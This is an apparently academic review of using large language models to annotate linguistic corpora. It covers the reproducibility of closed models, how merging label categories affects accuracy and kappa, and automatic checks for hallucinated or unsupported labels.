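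Open-weight models can also become unavailable if the researcher relies on a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports on eight model variants run on a hosted service. A month after the measurements, the host withdrew four of them, including the open-weight Gemma 3 12B. A researcher who has kept a copy of the weights can run an open-weight model elsewhere, which isn't possible with Claude 3.5.

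The two linguists' later study, *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, is easier to document. They replaced the long conversation with a single detailed prompt, tested it on several random samples, and sent it to GPT-5 through the API with each batch of lines. They then checked a sample from every decade and genre of the corpus. GPT-5 finished in under 60 hours for about $104. They estimate that the same work would take at least 400 hours by hand. A run this short leaves little time for the model to change partway through. But a linguist who wants to add another decade of texts a few years later may have to relabel the whole corpus with a newer model.

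### The argument over proprietary models in research

Researchers began objecting to closed models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Anna Rogers proposed that nobody should have to compare their work with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible (Willison, 2023). ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service in computational linguistics, now advises its reviewers not to demand such comparisons. The political scientist Arthur Spirling argued in 2023 that companies could change their training data or business model at any time. He urged researchers to build open alternatives together, according to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) ask psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise what they report.

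In 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks over several months to see whether language models' labels changed. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) that the labels varied enough to change later estimates and their statistical significance. The labels also varied more than those of human crowd workers, except for those from an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own machine, which varied less. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) lists Barrie and colleagues' advice, which is to prefer local open-weight models, justify any use of closed ones, and repeat the annotation over time and report the variance.

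Michaelov and colleagues give the fullest account of which conclusions a closed model can support. They accept using one to prove that some system can do a task, or to produce solutions that somebody then verifies, but not to support most claims about how a model behaves in general, because the next user may not get the same model.

Annotation falls between these cases. The study of *consider* makes claims about English, and if a linguist had checked every label, it wouldn't matter where the labels came from. Because only a sample was checked, its claims also depend on the assumption that GPT-5 labelled the other lines as it labelled the sample. This assumption covers one version of the model over a few days, not the future behaviour of a product.

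One defence of using closed models is accuracy. If a linguist tests several models on their own texts and a closed model makes half as many errors, that is a real benefit to the study. Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider's reported scores are no reason to choose a model, but a linguist who has run these tests isn't relying on reported scores. On Tichý and colleagues' evidence, the gap between the best closed and open models is now usually small, so the strength of this defence depends on the task.

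Another reason to use a closed model is convenience. Morin and Marttinen Larsson chose Claude because linguists could use it without programming or special hardware. Open-weight models have also become more convenient, since companies rent out access to them cheaply and some universities can use public computing centres. Tichý and colleagues ran all their open-weight models free of charge on a Czech research network. Somebody still has to set up such a system, which may be difficult for a linguist working alone.

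Using dated model versions partly addresses the problem of silent changes. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026), a study of party manifestos, used several models, fixed each to a dated version, and treated disagreement among them as a sign that a text was hard to score. Fixing the versions protects a study from a change in the default version, and comparing models may expose an error that only one of them makes. However, a dated version is no longer available once the provider retires it.

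Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reply that human annotators vary too. They object that Barrie and colleagues compared several different models with a single pool of crowd workers. A fairer test would use several pools, or new research assistants every month, and nobody knows how stable those labels would be. They propose counting a replication as successful if repeated runs give the same distribution of results, even if individual labels differ. This standard is sensible for a tool that involves chance, but researchers can repeat the runs only if the model version is still available. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend open-weight models.

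For a linguist, the most useful response to a model being closed is to archive its output. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends treating the raw output of each run as the primary record and dating every measurement. If a study keeps both the labels and the sentences, a reader can judge whether each sentence supports its label, even after the model is no longer available. The reader still can't find out why the model assigned a label, or how it would have labelled a different text.

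### What a study should record

Balloccu and colleagues found that 91% of the relevant papers gave their prompts, but only 53% provided a working repository of code or data. Among the peer-reviewed papers, 40% gave the model's version or at least the dates of the experiment, compared with 23% of the preprints. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the version and the prompt, but warns that old models can be hard to recover.

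| What to record | What it lets a later reader do |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact version and dates of the run | Identify the model and find out whether it still exists |
| Access by chat or API, and the data terms at the time | Judge whether the provider could have trained on the corpus |
| Whether memory, web search or other tools were on | Judge whether a label could have come from outside the prompt |
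| The full prompt, including guidelines, examples and any corrections | See what counted as evidence and which labels the scheme allowed |
| Settings, repeated requests and failed items | Repeat the procedure and count the items that dropped out |
| The raw answer for every item, before any repair | Find invented labels and altered input that later cleaning removed |
| Reference labels, and how people produced them | Score the output again and question the reference |
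| For an open-weight model: a copy of the weights, their source, and the hardware and software | Run the same model again |

The model's raw answers matter most for studying hallucination, because a final dataset doesn't show which answers were repaired, for example with Rathore and colleagues' default tags. Tichý and colleagues' tool logs every attempt, so a reader with access to the log can distinguish the model's first answer from later repairs.

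Publishing the whole record can cause problems. Tichý and colleagues don't release some of their texts because of licences. Morin and Marttinen Larsson published their labelled sentences and prompts, which may now be in the training data of newer models. This makes their 102 test sentences less reliable for testing those models. As a compromise, a project can publish each label with the identifier of its corpus line instead of the text. It can also keep a small set of reference labels private for testing later models.

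## Are coarse-grained annotation tasks safer, and why?

Coarse-grained tasks, such as deciding whether a noun is singular or plural, are safer in two ways. A short list of labels nearly eliminates invented labels, and broad categories usually bring higher scores than narrow ones. Linguists who annotate with a language model, closed or open, often defend their results by saying that the task is coarse-grained and so leaves little room to hallucinate. This is only a partial defence, because some tasks with only two labels are hard, and a high score on a coarse task can hide many labels that the text doesn't support.

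### Why broad categories help

The clearest advantage of coarse-grained tasks is that invented labels are rare and easy to spot when the list of labels is short. GPT-4 seldom produced an invalid tag even with the 17 word classes in Rathore and colleagues' study. An invented lemma is harder to spot because it may look just like a real headword.

Some mistakes also stop counting as errors when the categories are broad. A model that tags *thoughts* as a singular noun is wrong under CLAWS7, which separates singular from plural, but right under a scheme with a single noun tag. Merging the two categories removes the error without improving the model's analysis of the sentence.

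Sometimes a broad category also needs less evidence. The sentence "The sheep slept" doesn't show whether there was one sheep or several. A scheme that offers only "singular noun" and "plural noun" therefore forces a guess, but the sentence does support the label "noun". A text supports a broad label if every reading it leaves open falls within that category, and in such cases a coarser scheme replaces an unsupported label with a supported one.

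Finally, people agree more on broad categories than on fine ones. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which chatbots use far more often than people do. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 uses of it. Their seven labels distinguished, for example, a correction that nothing in the context called for from one that repeated a point already settled. The annotators chose the same label in 66 cases. When the researchers merged the seven labels into three (substantive, optional and defective), agreement rose to 77 cases. Merging resolved only 11 of the 34 disagreements because, in the other 23, the annotators had chosen labels from different broad categories.

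This problem has a longer history in work on word senses. According to *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), many researchers think that WordNet, a widely used database of English word senses, draws finer distinctions than either people or programs can reliably reproduce. Some researchers have responded by merging senses into coarser groups. In 1999, Resnik and Yarowsky suggested instead keeping the fine senses but giving some distinctions more weight than others in the scoring. A linguist could then count confusing two related senses of *bank* as a smaller error than confusing a riverbank with a financial institution.

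Human disagreement limits what a model's score can mean. If competent annotators can't apply a distinction consistently, the reference labels for it are partly arbitrary, and a model can hardly match them except by luck or by having seen them before.

### What merging does to accuracy and kappa

Merging categories after annotation cannot lower accuracy. If the model's label matches the reference label, both are converted to the same broader label and still match. Some mismatches may also become matches. For example, if the model labels a singular noun as plural, the error disappears when both categories are merged into "noun".

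The proof holds for any merger, even a senseless one that puts verbs and commas in the same category. If a linguist merged everything into a single category, accuracy would reach 100%, but the labels would carry no information. The proof applies only to labels the model has already assigned. A new prompt that offers only the broad categories gives the model a different task, and its accuracy might be higher or lower.

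Kappa can fall when labels are merged, because merging changes the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a sample contains 45 singular nouns (A1), 45 plural nouns (A2) and 10 verbs (B), and a model mislabels ten items. It might label five singular nouns as plural and five plural nouns as singular, or it might label five singular nouns as verbs and five verbs as singular nouns. Either way, its accuracy is 0.90 and its label totals match the reference totals. Chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.415) / (1 − 0.415), or 0.83. The table shows what happens when the linguist merges A1 and A2 into "noun".

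| The ten errors | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural nouns confused | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Singular nouns and verbs confused | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.44 | 0.80 → 0.72 |

In the lower row, none of the errors lies inside the merged category, so accuracy stays at 0.90. But 90% of the items are now nouns, which raises chance agreement to 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82 and lowers kappa to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The model still finds only half of the verbs, and plural nouns, which it had labelled perfectly, no longer form a separate category that raises its kappa and macro F1.

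Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, gives the general rule. Merging two categories raises kappa exactly when

(observed confusions between the two) / (confusions expected by chance) > 1 − κ

where κ is the value before the merger. The expected confusions are those that would occur if both annotators kept their totals for each label but assigned the labels at random. In the example, chance predicts that 40.5% of items would involve a confusion of singular with plural, and 1 − κ is 0.17. The upper row has 10% such confusions, a ratio of 0.25, so kappa rises. The lower row has none, so kappa falls.

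Warrens proves that, apart from trivial cases, any table with three or more categories has at least one way to merge categories that raises kappa and at least one that lowers it. In one example, with data from 1960, 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. The parents agreed in 70% of cases, with a kappa of 0.49. Merging types 1 and 2 raised raw agreement the most, to 82%, but lowered kappa to 0.31. Merging types 2 and 3 raised raw agreement the least, to 78%, but raised kappa to 0.56. Ranking the mergers by accuracy would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by kappa.

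Repeated merging can change kappa even more. For five categories of occupation among British fathers and sons, kappa was 0.18. Warrens merged the five categories into two in different ways and obtained 0.41 and −0.28, the latter worse than chance. A linguist who reports a good kappa for a coarse scheme should therefore say who chose the categories and when. Warrens warns that categories merged for statistical reasons alone may be more reliable but no longer make sense as a measure of what the researcher wanted to study.

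In the noun example, merging singular nouns with verbs would raise kappa from 0.83 to 1 in the dataset where the model confuses them, but no linguist would want the merged category. The temptation to merge categories for higher agreement is harder to notice with discourse functions, because almost any two neighbouring categories can be given a plausible common name.

### How much the number of labels matters

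A model that knows nothing about an item is more likely to guess correctly from two labels than from 139. Kalai and colleagues have a theorem that limits how much of the error rate this can explain. It covers multiple-choice questions that have exactly one right answer and no "I don't know" option:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and C is the number of choices. The last term, opt, measures how hard it is to recognise a right answer. It is the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can achieve, with any cut-off, when used to classify answers as valid or invalid in Kalai and colleagues' test.

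The factor 2 × (1 − 1/C) is 1 for two labels, 1.6 for five and 1.99 for 139. If the right label is equally hard to recognise in both cases, going from two labels to 139 at most doubles the bound. Any larger difference in the bound between tasks must come from opt, which depends on the distinction, the text and the model.

Kalai and colleagues' own example has only two choices. A model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model, an older type, predicts each word from the two before it. Those two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model has no basis for choosing between *her* and *his*. Its opt is 1/2, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 1/2. Current models use far more context, but a researcher can put them in much the same position by supplying a concordance line too short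 to contain the evidence.

The theorem is a reason to doubt that a short list makes a task easy, but it doesn't provide an expected error rate for annotation. Like Kalai and colleagues' other bounds, it concerns base models. It also counts all errors, including misclassifications, and assumes exactly one right answer, which many linguistic items don't have. Nobody outside the company can calculate opt for a closed-source model.

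### Nine tasks with different label sets

The benchmark by Tichý and colleagues lets readers compare tasks directly. It covers 293 runs and more than 400,000 scored annotations, which the researchers began collecting in November 2025. They chose tasks that conventional language-processing tools didn't handle reliably, and for which they had reference labels and enough expertise to write the kind of instructions a human annotator would get. The table lists the tasks roughly from most permitted answers to fewest.

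| Task | Permitted answers | Best accuracy | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas of Old English words | Open (dictionary headwords) | 98.74% | Weakest run: 69.37% |
| Modern spelling of early printed texts and letters | Open | 97.98% | Models generally above 97% |
| Corrections of *in*, *on* and *at* in learners' speech | Open | 93.61% | Weakest model: 87.3% |
| Word classes in letters, 1690–1784 | 139 tags | About 97% | Qwen3.8-27B about 2.5 points lower |
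| Functions of *like* | Four functions and a remainder class | About 95% | Human experts: 98% |
| Identity of ambiguous Middle English forms | Four nouns and "other" | Over 99% | Two human annotators: 93% and 99% |
| Types of adverbial *-ing* clause | Three types | About 98% | Small models above 90% |
| Number of Old English nouns | Singular or plural | About 98% | Qwen3.8-27B: 61% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Positive or negative | 95.25% | Weakest model: 92.25% |

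The best scores don't rise as the list of labels gets shorter. Models did better with 139 word classes than with five labels for *like* or two for film reviews, and one of the highest scores in the table is for lemmas, which have thousands of possible answers.

The tasks differ in many ways besides granularity, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. For the lemmas, the models also received each word's class, and a program checked their answers against a dictionary. For the Old English nouns, they received the grammatical case. Only eight models completed all nine tasks. A task with an open set of answers can also be easier than it looks. In the spelling task, about 74% of the words needed no change, so a program that changed nothing would score that much. Still, the table shows that a linguist can't predict a model's accuracy from the length of the label list.

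Qwen3.8-27B, the small open-weight model, is the clearest example. It nearly matched the best model on the task with 139 tags but fell about 37 points behind on the task with two. The noun endings in this binary task could be either singular or plural, so the model has to work out the number from the context and the grammatical case. If singular and plural were equally common, guessing would be right half the time, and an accuracy of 61% would give a kappa of only about 0.22. The model's macro F1 was also 61%, so it can't have given the same answer every time, because that would have produced a macro F1 of at most 50%.

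Some of the errors arise because a scheme is too coarse. The film-review task has no label for mixed opinions. The reference label for "light, cute and forgettable" is positive, but GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mini both answered negative, on the reasonable ground that *forgettable* outweighs the mild praise. The dataset's creators derived the labels automatically from each reviewer's overall verdict on the film, so the reference label describes the whole review, and the few words the model received aren't enough to determine it. A model could match the reference by luck, or because it had seen this well-known dataset in training, but the text would support the opposite label equally well.

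Other errors come from unclear guidelines. In the task on learners' prepositions, models often accepted uses that the human annotator had corrected, such as "I have been in Belfast", which is natural English in some contexts. The annotator had also corrected some uses that differ only by region or style. Tichý and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different ideas of what is acceptable and to the original annotation's lack of detailed criteria. Fewer labels wouldn't have helped, because the uncertainty was about which uses counted as errors.

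In fine-grained schemes, accuracy can hide poor performance on rare tags. With 139 word classes, these tags kept the best macro F1 about ten points below the best accuracy. To improve this, Tichý and colleagues tried one prompt containing the complete tagging guide, with its examples of rare tags, and another containing letters that people had already tagged. Accuracy was roughly the same with both, but macro F1 was about 10% better with the tagged letters. For a study of a rare construction, that difference could matter more than overall accuracy.

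### Two labels and a narrow distinction

A scheme with few labels can still be fine-grained, because a yes-or-no question can be about a very fine distinction. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 64 stories that Mandarin speakers of different ages told from pictures. For each of 17 story elements, two trained annotators and four models decided only whether the element was present or absent.

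In one story, a dog steals sausages from a boy's bag. The goal counts as present if the speaker says the dog wanted to eat the sausages, the attempt if the speaker says it was grabbing them, and the outcome if the speaker says it ate or got them. The three elements involve the same dog and sausages and differ mainly in whether the action is intended, under way or complete. Every decision is binary, yet kappa varied widely between kinds of element.

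| Element | Between the two people | Average of four models with people | DeepSeek-R1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time ("one day") | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Outcome | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Location | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Reaction at the end of an episode | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Goal | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Feeling or perception that starts an episode | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Attempt | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

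Elements that speakers name openly, such as a time, were easier than those that require an inference. People also found attempts hard, but the models' agreement fell much further than theirs. Some of the variation may come from kappa itself, which tends to be lower when almost everybody mentions an element or almost everybody omits it. Agreement on goals also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. The smallest model, which is light enough for researchers to run themselves, had a kappa of 0.28, while the other three ranged from 0.67 to 0.79.

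DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the human annotators overall (0.79, compared with 0.87 among the annotators themselves), but it was the worst of the four models at recognising locations, which looks like one of the simplest questions in the scheme. A linguist who checked only the overall score would miss this. The number of labels doesn't help predict such failures, because it is the same in every row.

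### The same texts at two levels

The fairest way to test granularity is to score the same annotations at a coarse and a fine level. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) did this for the introductions of linguistics articles. They used John Swales's model, in which an introduction establishes a territory, opens a niche in it and occupies the niche. These three moves are divided into ten narrower steps. An introduction can establish a territory, for example, by claiming that a topic is important, making generalisations about it or reviewing earlier research.

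GPT-5.5 divided 32 published introductions into segments and labeled each segment with a step. Its prompt included the human annotators' manual, three worked examples, and an instruction to identify the move before the step. Two graduate students annotated the same introductions, 16 each. The researchers compared both sets of labels with expert annotations, sentence by sentence.

| | GPT-5.5 | Graduate students |
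|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten steps | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy on three moves | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Share of step errors that stay within the right move | 68% | 64% |

The bottom row follows from the other two. About two thirds of GPT-5.5's errors disappear when the ten steps are merged into three moves, because in those cases the model had chosen the wrong step within the right move. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from about 0.64 to 0.82 if the labels are spread over sentences roughly as GPT-5.5 spread them over segments in a larger set of introductions. *Assessing LLM-assisted genre analysis beyond the English context* (Yu, 2025) reports a similar result from Kim and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same kind of task in 2024 and reached 92.3% on moves and 80.2% on steps.

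Merging also brought GPT-5.5's scores closer to the students', from almost six points behind on steps to only one point behind on moves. Much of the difference came from a single step, claiming that a topic is important, on which GPT-5.5's F1 was 0.46 and the students' was 0.70. This weakness nearly disappears at the level of moves. That is fine for a study that counts moves, but the 90% doesn't support a claim about how often authors stress the importance of their topic. Some steps were hard for both GPT-5.5 and the students. For continuing a tradition of research, F1 was 0.32 for GPT-5.5 and 0.23 for the students, so a low score there may reflect the category more than the model.

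Discourse relations show the same tendency on a different measure. In "She missed the bus. She was late for work", the reader has to infer the connection because no word such as *so* marks it. A standard scheme classifies such relations at three levels, with four broad senses at the first (temporal, contingency, comparison and expansion), 17 narrower ones at the second and up to 28 at the third. Since readers often disagree, one corpus keeps the full spread of answers from at least ten people for each relation. *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, 2025) compares that spread with GPT-4o's using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

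For English, GPT-4o's distance from the human answers was 0.37 with four senses, 0.56 with 17 and 0.66 at the finest level. Some of the improvement with fewer senses is automatic, because adding up the probabilities of narrow senses to get a broad one can never increase the distance, just as merging labels can never lower accuracy. GPT-4o's answers still differed noticeably from the human ones with four senses, and a much smaller model that Costa and Kosseim trained for the task did better at every level.

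The size of the units also affects how coarse an annotation is. In Yu's preliminary tests for a study of Italian chief executives' statements, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconsistent when a sentence could have several moves. Yu's final prompt therefore required one label per sentence, based on the main clause. This made the task easier but, as Yu acknowledges, may miss functions that appear only in subordinate clauses. The dataset then does not show when a sentence had a second function, even if every label is correct.

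### Guesses that a coarse scheme hides

An unsupported label is more likely to match the reference under a coarse scheme. Suppose a model has good evidence for 80 of 100 items and labels those correctly, but has no evidence for the other 20 and picks a label at random. If all labels are equally common, an average of 10 of the 20 guesses will match the reference in a two-label scheme, giving 90% accuracy, compared with 2 guesses and 82% accuracy in a ten-label scheme.

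| Number of labels | Lucky guesses | Accuracy | Unsupported labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 84% | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 20 |

The model guesses equally often in every row, but with two labels half of its guesses are correct by chance. Under these assumptions the error rate is the share of guesses multiplied by (1 − 1/C), where C is the number of labels. The same factor appears in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. If a linguist finds a 5% error rate on a two-label task, 10% of the labels might therefore be guesses.

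Guesses are even harder to detect when categories are uneven in size. If 90% of items belong to one category and the model always guesses that category, about 18 of its 20 guesses will match the reference, as long as the items without evidence are typical of the rest. Accuracy is then 98%, although a fifth of the labels have no basis in the text. Many linguistic categories are this uneven. For instance, only 11.5% of Morin and Marttinen Larsson's random examples of *consider* were evaluative, so a model that always answered "not evaluative" would be right most of the time without reading the examples.

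Models' unsupported labels can match the truth far more often than random guesses would. GPT-5.6 Luna's memory shortcuts were nearly always true, and they occurred even when it had only five age brackets or six countries to choose from.

Merging labels after annotation can hide guesses in the same way. If the text doesn't show whether *like* is a discourse marker or a clause-medial pragmatic marker, merging both labels into "discourse-pragmatic use" makes a guess between them harmless, because the text supports the broader label. But if the text also leaves open whether *like* is an ordinary verb, the broader label is still a guess, and it is now more likely to match the reference.

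Even a two-label scheme benefits from a third option, such as "cannot determine". The extra label makes the scheme slightly finer and may lower its accuracy, but a model that uses it marks the items on which it would otherwise have guessed. It also helps to collect narrower labels where the guidelines define them clearly, and merge them later if the study needs only the broad categories. A linguist can combine singular and plural nouns afterwards, but can't recover the distinction from a column that contains only "noun".

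## Which automatic checks find hallucinated labels?

Automatic checks are good at finding invented labels and altered input but much worse at finding unsupported labels. Comparing strings cannot show whether a sentence supports the label "singular", so researchers look for indirect signs, such as labels that change between runs, disagreement between models or low confidence. These signs pick out many doubtful items, but they miss labels that a model gives confidently and consistently without evidence.

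| Check | What it finds or prevents | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting output to a list | Invented labels | Unsupported labels, which it can make more common |
| Making the model repeat the target words | Altered input, and answers about the wrong word | Any permitted label for the right word |
| Looking labels up in a dictionary | Invented labels in an open set | Real lemmas that are wrong in context |
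| Repeating the run | Unstable guesses | Errors the model makes every time |
| Comparing different models | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that models share |
| Asking for confidence | Labels the model is unsure of | Confident errors, including memory shortcuts |
| Reconstructing the text from its label | Labels the model applies inconsistently | A category the model misunderstands consistently |

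### Restricting the answer to a list

A model writes a label one token at a time. In restricted decoding, a program blocks every token at each step that can't lead to a permitted label. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) arrange the labels as a tree. If a scheme for film reviews includes "very positive" and "very negative", a model that starts with *very* can continue only with *positive* or *negative*. Every branch ends in a permitted label, so the model can't invent one.

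Linguists can also use this method with some closed-source models, because the provider applies the restriction. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* describes a version that accepts up to 1,000 listed values, which is enough for the 139 word classes in the eighteenth-century letters but not for all the headwords in an Old English dictionary.

Blocking tokens also forces the model to choose a listed label. Suppose a model is about to label *sheep* in "The sheep slept" and gives a probability of 60% to "cannot determine", 25% to "singular" and 15% to "plural". If the list contains only "singular" and "plural", the program deletes the most probable answer and rescales the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model will usually answer "singular", and the output doesn't show that it would otherwise have abstained. An abstention label therefore has to be on the list as well as in the instructions.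 OpenAI warns that its restriction "can result in hallucinations" if the input is unrelated to the required format, and suggests telling the model to return an empty value in such cases.

Restricting a model's answers to a fixed list may discourage abstention even when the list includes it. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested three small open-weight Qwen models on choosing a software tool for a request, in English and Korean. Each prompt offered ten tools and told the model to answer "None" if none suited the request. Compared with free answers, the restriction clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. When there was a suitable tool, the restriction helped the models name it.

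Some of this effect came from limiting the models to one line. Compared with unrestricted one-line answers, the restriction turned 698 failures into correct abstentions, but 545 of those failures had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the restriction fixes the form of an answer but not the judgment behind it. Larger commercial models may behave differently, and the models were choosing tools rather than annotating, but a linguist can easily run the same comparison on a sample.

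Cook and Song reach a compatible result for classification. They tested 11 open-weight models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels and found that restricting the output rarely changed accuracy significantly. Replacing the labels with single-token codes such as A, B and C, a common simplification, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

Restricting the model to permitted labels also removes a useful sign that the scheme has gaps. If an unrestricted model keeps answering "clause-initial pragmatic marker" when the scheme has no such label, the linguist learns that some uses of *like* don't fit the scheme. A restricted model gives those uses permitted labels, so they look like all the others. It therefore makes sense to run a small sample without the restriction first.

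### Making the model repeat the target

Tichý and colleagues' tool marks the target word in its context and requires the model to copy it into the answer. If the copy doesn't match, the tool can automatically repeat the request. This catches answers in which the model has labelled a neighbouring word, which would look normal without the copy. However, if a line contains *like* twice, the copied word alone doesn't show which one the model labelled, so the answer should also include a neighbouring word or a position number.

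When a model labels every word of a sentence, one missing word can shift all the later labels by one place. To prevent this, Rathore and colleagues had GPT-4 write each word beside its tag, and a program found the longest series of words in the same order in both the original and the output. If the original is "Dogs chase black cats" and the model returns tags for *Dogs*, *chase* and *cats*, the program matches those three and identifies *black* as missing. Repeated words can be ambiguous. If the model drops one *had* from "she had had enough", the program can't determine which *had* the remaining tag belongs to.

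The same comparison also catches invented quotations. Searching the source articles would have exposed all eight questions that ChatGPT invented in Curry and colleagues' study. A match shows that the model copied the words correctly, but those words may not support its label.

### Looking lemmas up in a dictionary

For open label sets, a linguist can use a validator, a fixed program that checks each answer against a rule or a large list and can prompt the model for another. Tichý and colleagues tested one on 2,846 words from Ælfric's *Catholic Homilies*, a collection of Old English sermons. For each word, the model received the surrounding text, the word class and some grammatical information, and had to return the dictionary headword.

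The validator then looked for the answer among the headwords of the right word class in the Bosworth-Toller dictionary. It accepted exact matches and ignored certain predefined spelling differences, such as capital letters or *þ* for *ð*. If it found no match, it ranked similar headwords by edit distance, the number of letter changes needed to turn one word into another. Changes common in Old English spelling, such as a different vowel, a doubled letter, a final *-e* or the prefix *ge-*, counted for less. The validator added up to 30 of the closest headwords to the original prompt, and the model answered again. For instance, if a model had answered *bocu* for *bocum* ("books"), the list would probably have included the correct headword, *boc*.

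The validator intervened in about 9% of the models' predictions across 13 runs (3,418 of 36,998). The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled | No change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling adjusted by the validator alone | 563 | 560 | 1 | 2 |
| Model asked to answer again | 2,855 | 2,155 | 219 | 481 |
| Total | 3,418 | 2,715 | 220 | 483 |

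Accuracy rose in every run, by a median of 6.54 percentage points, as did macro F1, by a median of 20.47. Qwen3.8-27B gained most (12.65 and 29.81 points) but still finished below the other models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview finished with the highest accuracy and the highest macro F1 (92.70%).

Macro F1 rose more partly because of how it treats invented lemmas. Suppose a text contains ten lemmas, each occurring ten times. A model labels 95 of the 100 words correctly and gives the other five, from five different lemmas, five different invented headwords. Accuracy is 95%. In macro F1, however, each invented headword counts as a category with a score of zero:

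(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.947 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 0.65

If the validator corrects all five, accuracy rises by 5 points and macro F1 by 35. But macro F1 can also rise without any corrections. If the model replaces the five invented headwords with five wrong ones from the same text, accuracy stays at 95%, while macro F1 rises to about 0.95 because the invented categories have disappeared. The errors are also harder to see than before. In the experiment most interventions did correct the answer, so such replacements can explain only part of the gain.

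The dictionary probably caused some of the 220 spoiled answers. It lacks several headwords that the reference labels use, including *mann* ("man"), and lists *swilce* as an adverb but not as a preposition. A model that correctly answered *mann* would have had to change its answer. The dictionary also contains variant headwords such as *self* and *sylf*, so the validator could accept a reasonable answer that didn't match the reference.

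A validator can't detect a real lemma that is wrong in context. Both *fot* ("foot") and *fæt* ("vessel") are real nouns, so a dictionary lookup would accept either as the lemma of *fet*, although only *fot* makes sense where the text is about feet. The form *þa* belongs under *se* when it means "the" or "those" and under *þa* when it means "then", and only the context shows which. Asking the model to replace an invented lemma can even make the error undetectable by lookup, if the new lemma is real but wrong.

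### Repeating the run

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Tichý and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 on their task with 115 uses of *like* and measured how well repeated runs agreed.

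| Model | Kappa between runs at lower temperatures | Highest temperature tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking | About 0.77–0.80 (from 0 to 1) | Both runs failed at 1.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.89–0.92 (from 0 to 1) | 0.74 at 1.5, with 28 of 345 answers unusable |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 (at 0 and 0.5) | 0.88 at 2, with one answer unusable |

Most failures at high temperatures were formatting failures. Changing the temperature within a moderate range had little effect on label quality, and DeepSeek was slightly more accurate at 1 than at 0. DeepSeek's results were not repeatable even at a temperature of 0.

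Running the same item twice can expose a guess if the model gives two labels similar probabilities. If it gives "singular" a probability of 55% and "plural" 45%, and samples its answer from those probabilities, two runs will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). But if it gives *entertainment* a probability of 97% for the garden sentence, two runs will disagree only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), even though the text doesn't support the label. At a temperature of zero, even the 55% guess would normally come out the same on every run, so a linguist who uses that setting to make a study repeatable loses most of the information that repetition could provide. Changing the input between runs, for example by masking names, can expose errors that identical runs miss.

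### Comparing different models

Comparing two models' labels works well if the models make different errors. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of items in a two-label task. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items, so the comparison exposes nine in ten of each model's errors. If they mislabel the same items, it exposes none. With two labels, models that are both wrong always agree, so this check is weaker on tasks with few labels than on tasks with many.

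Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent checks.

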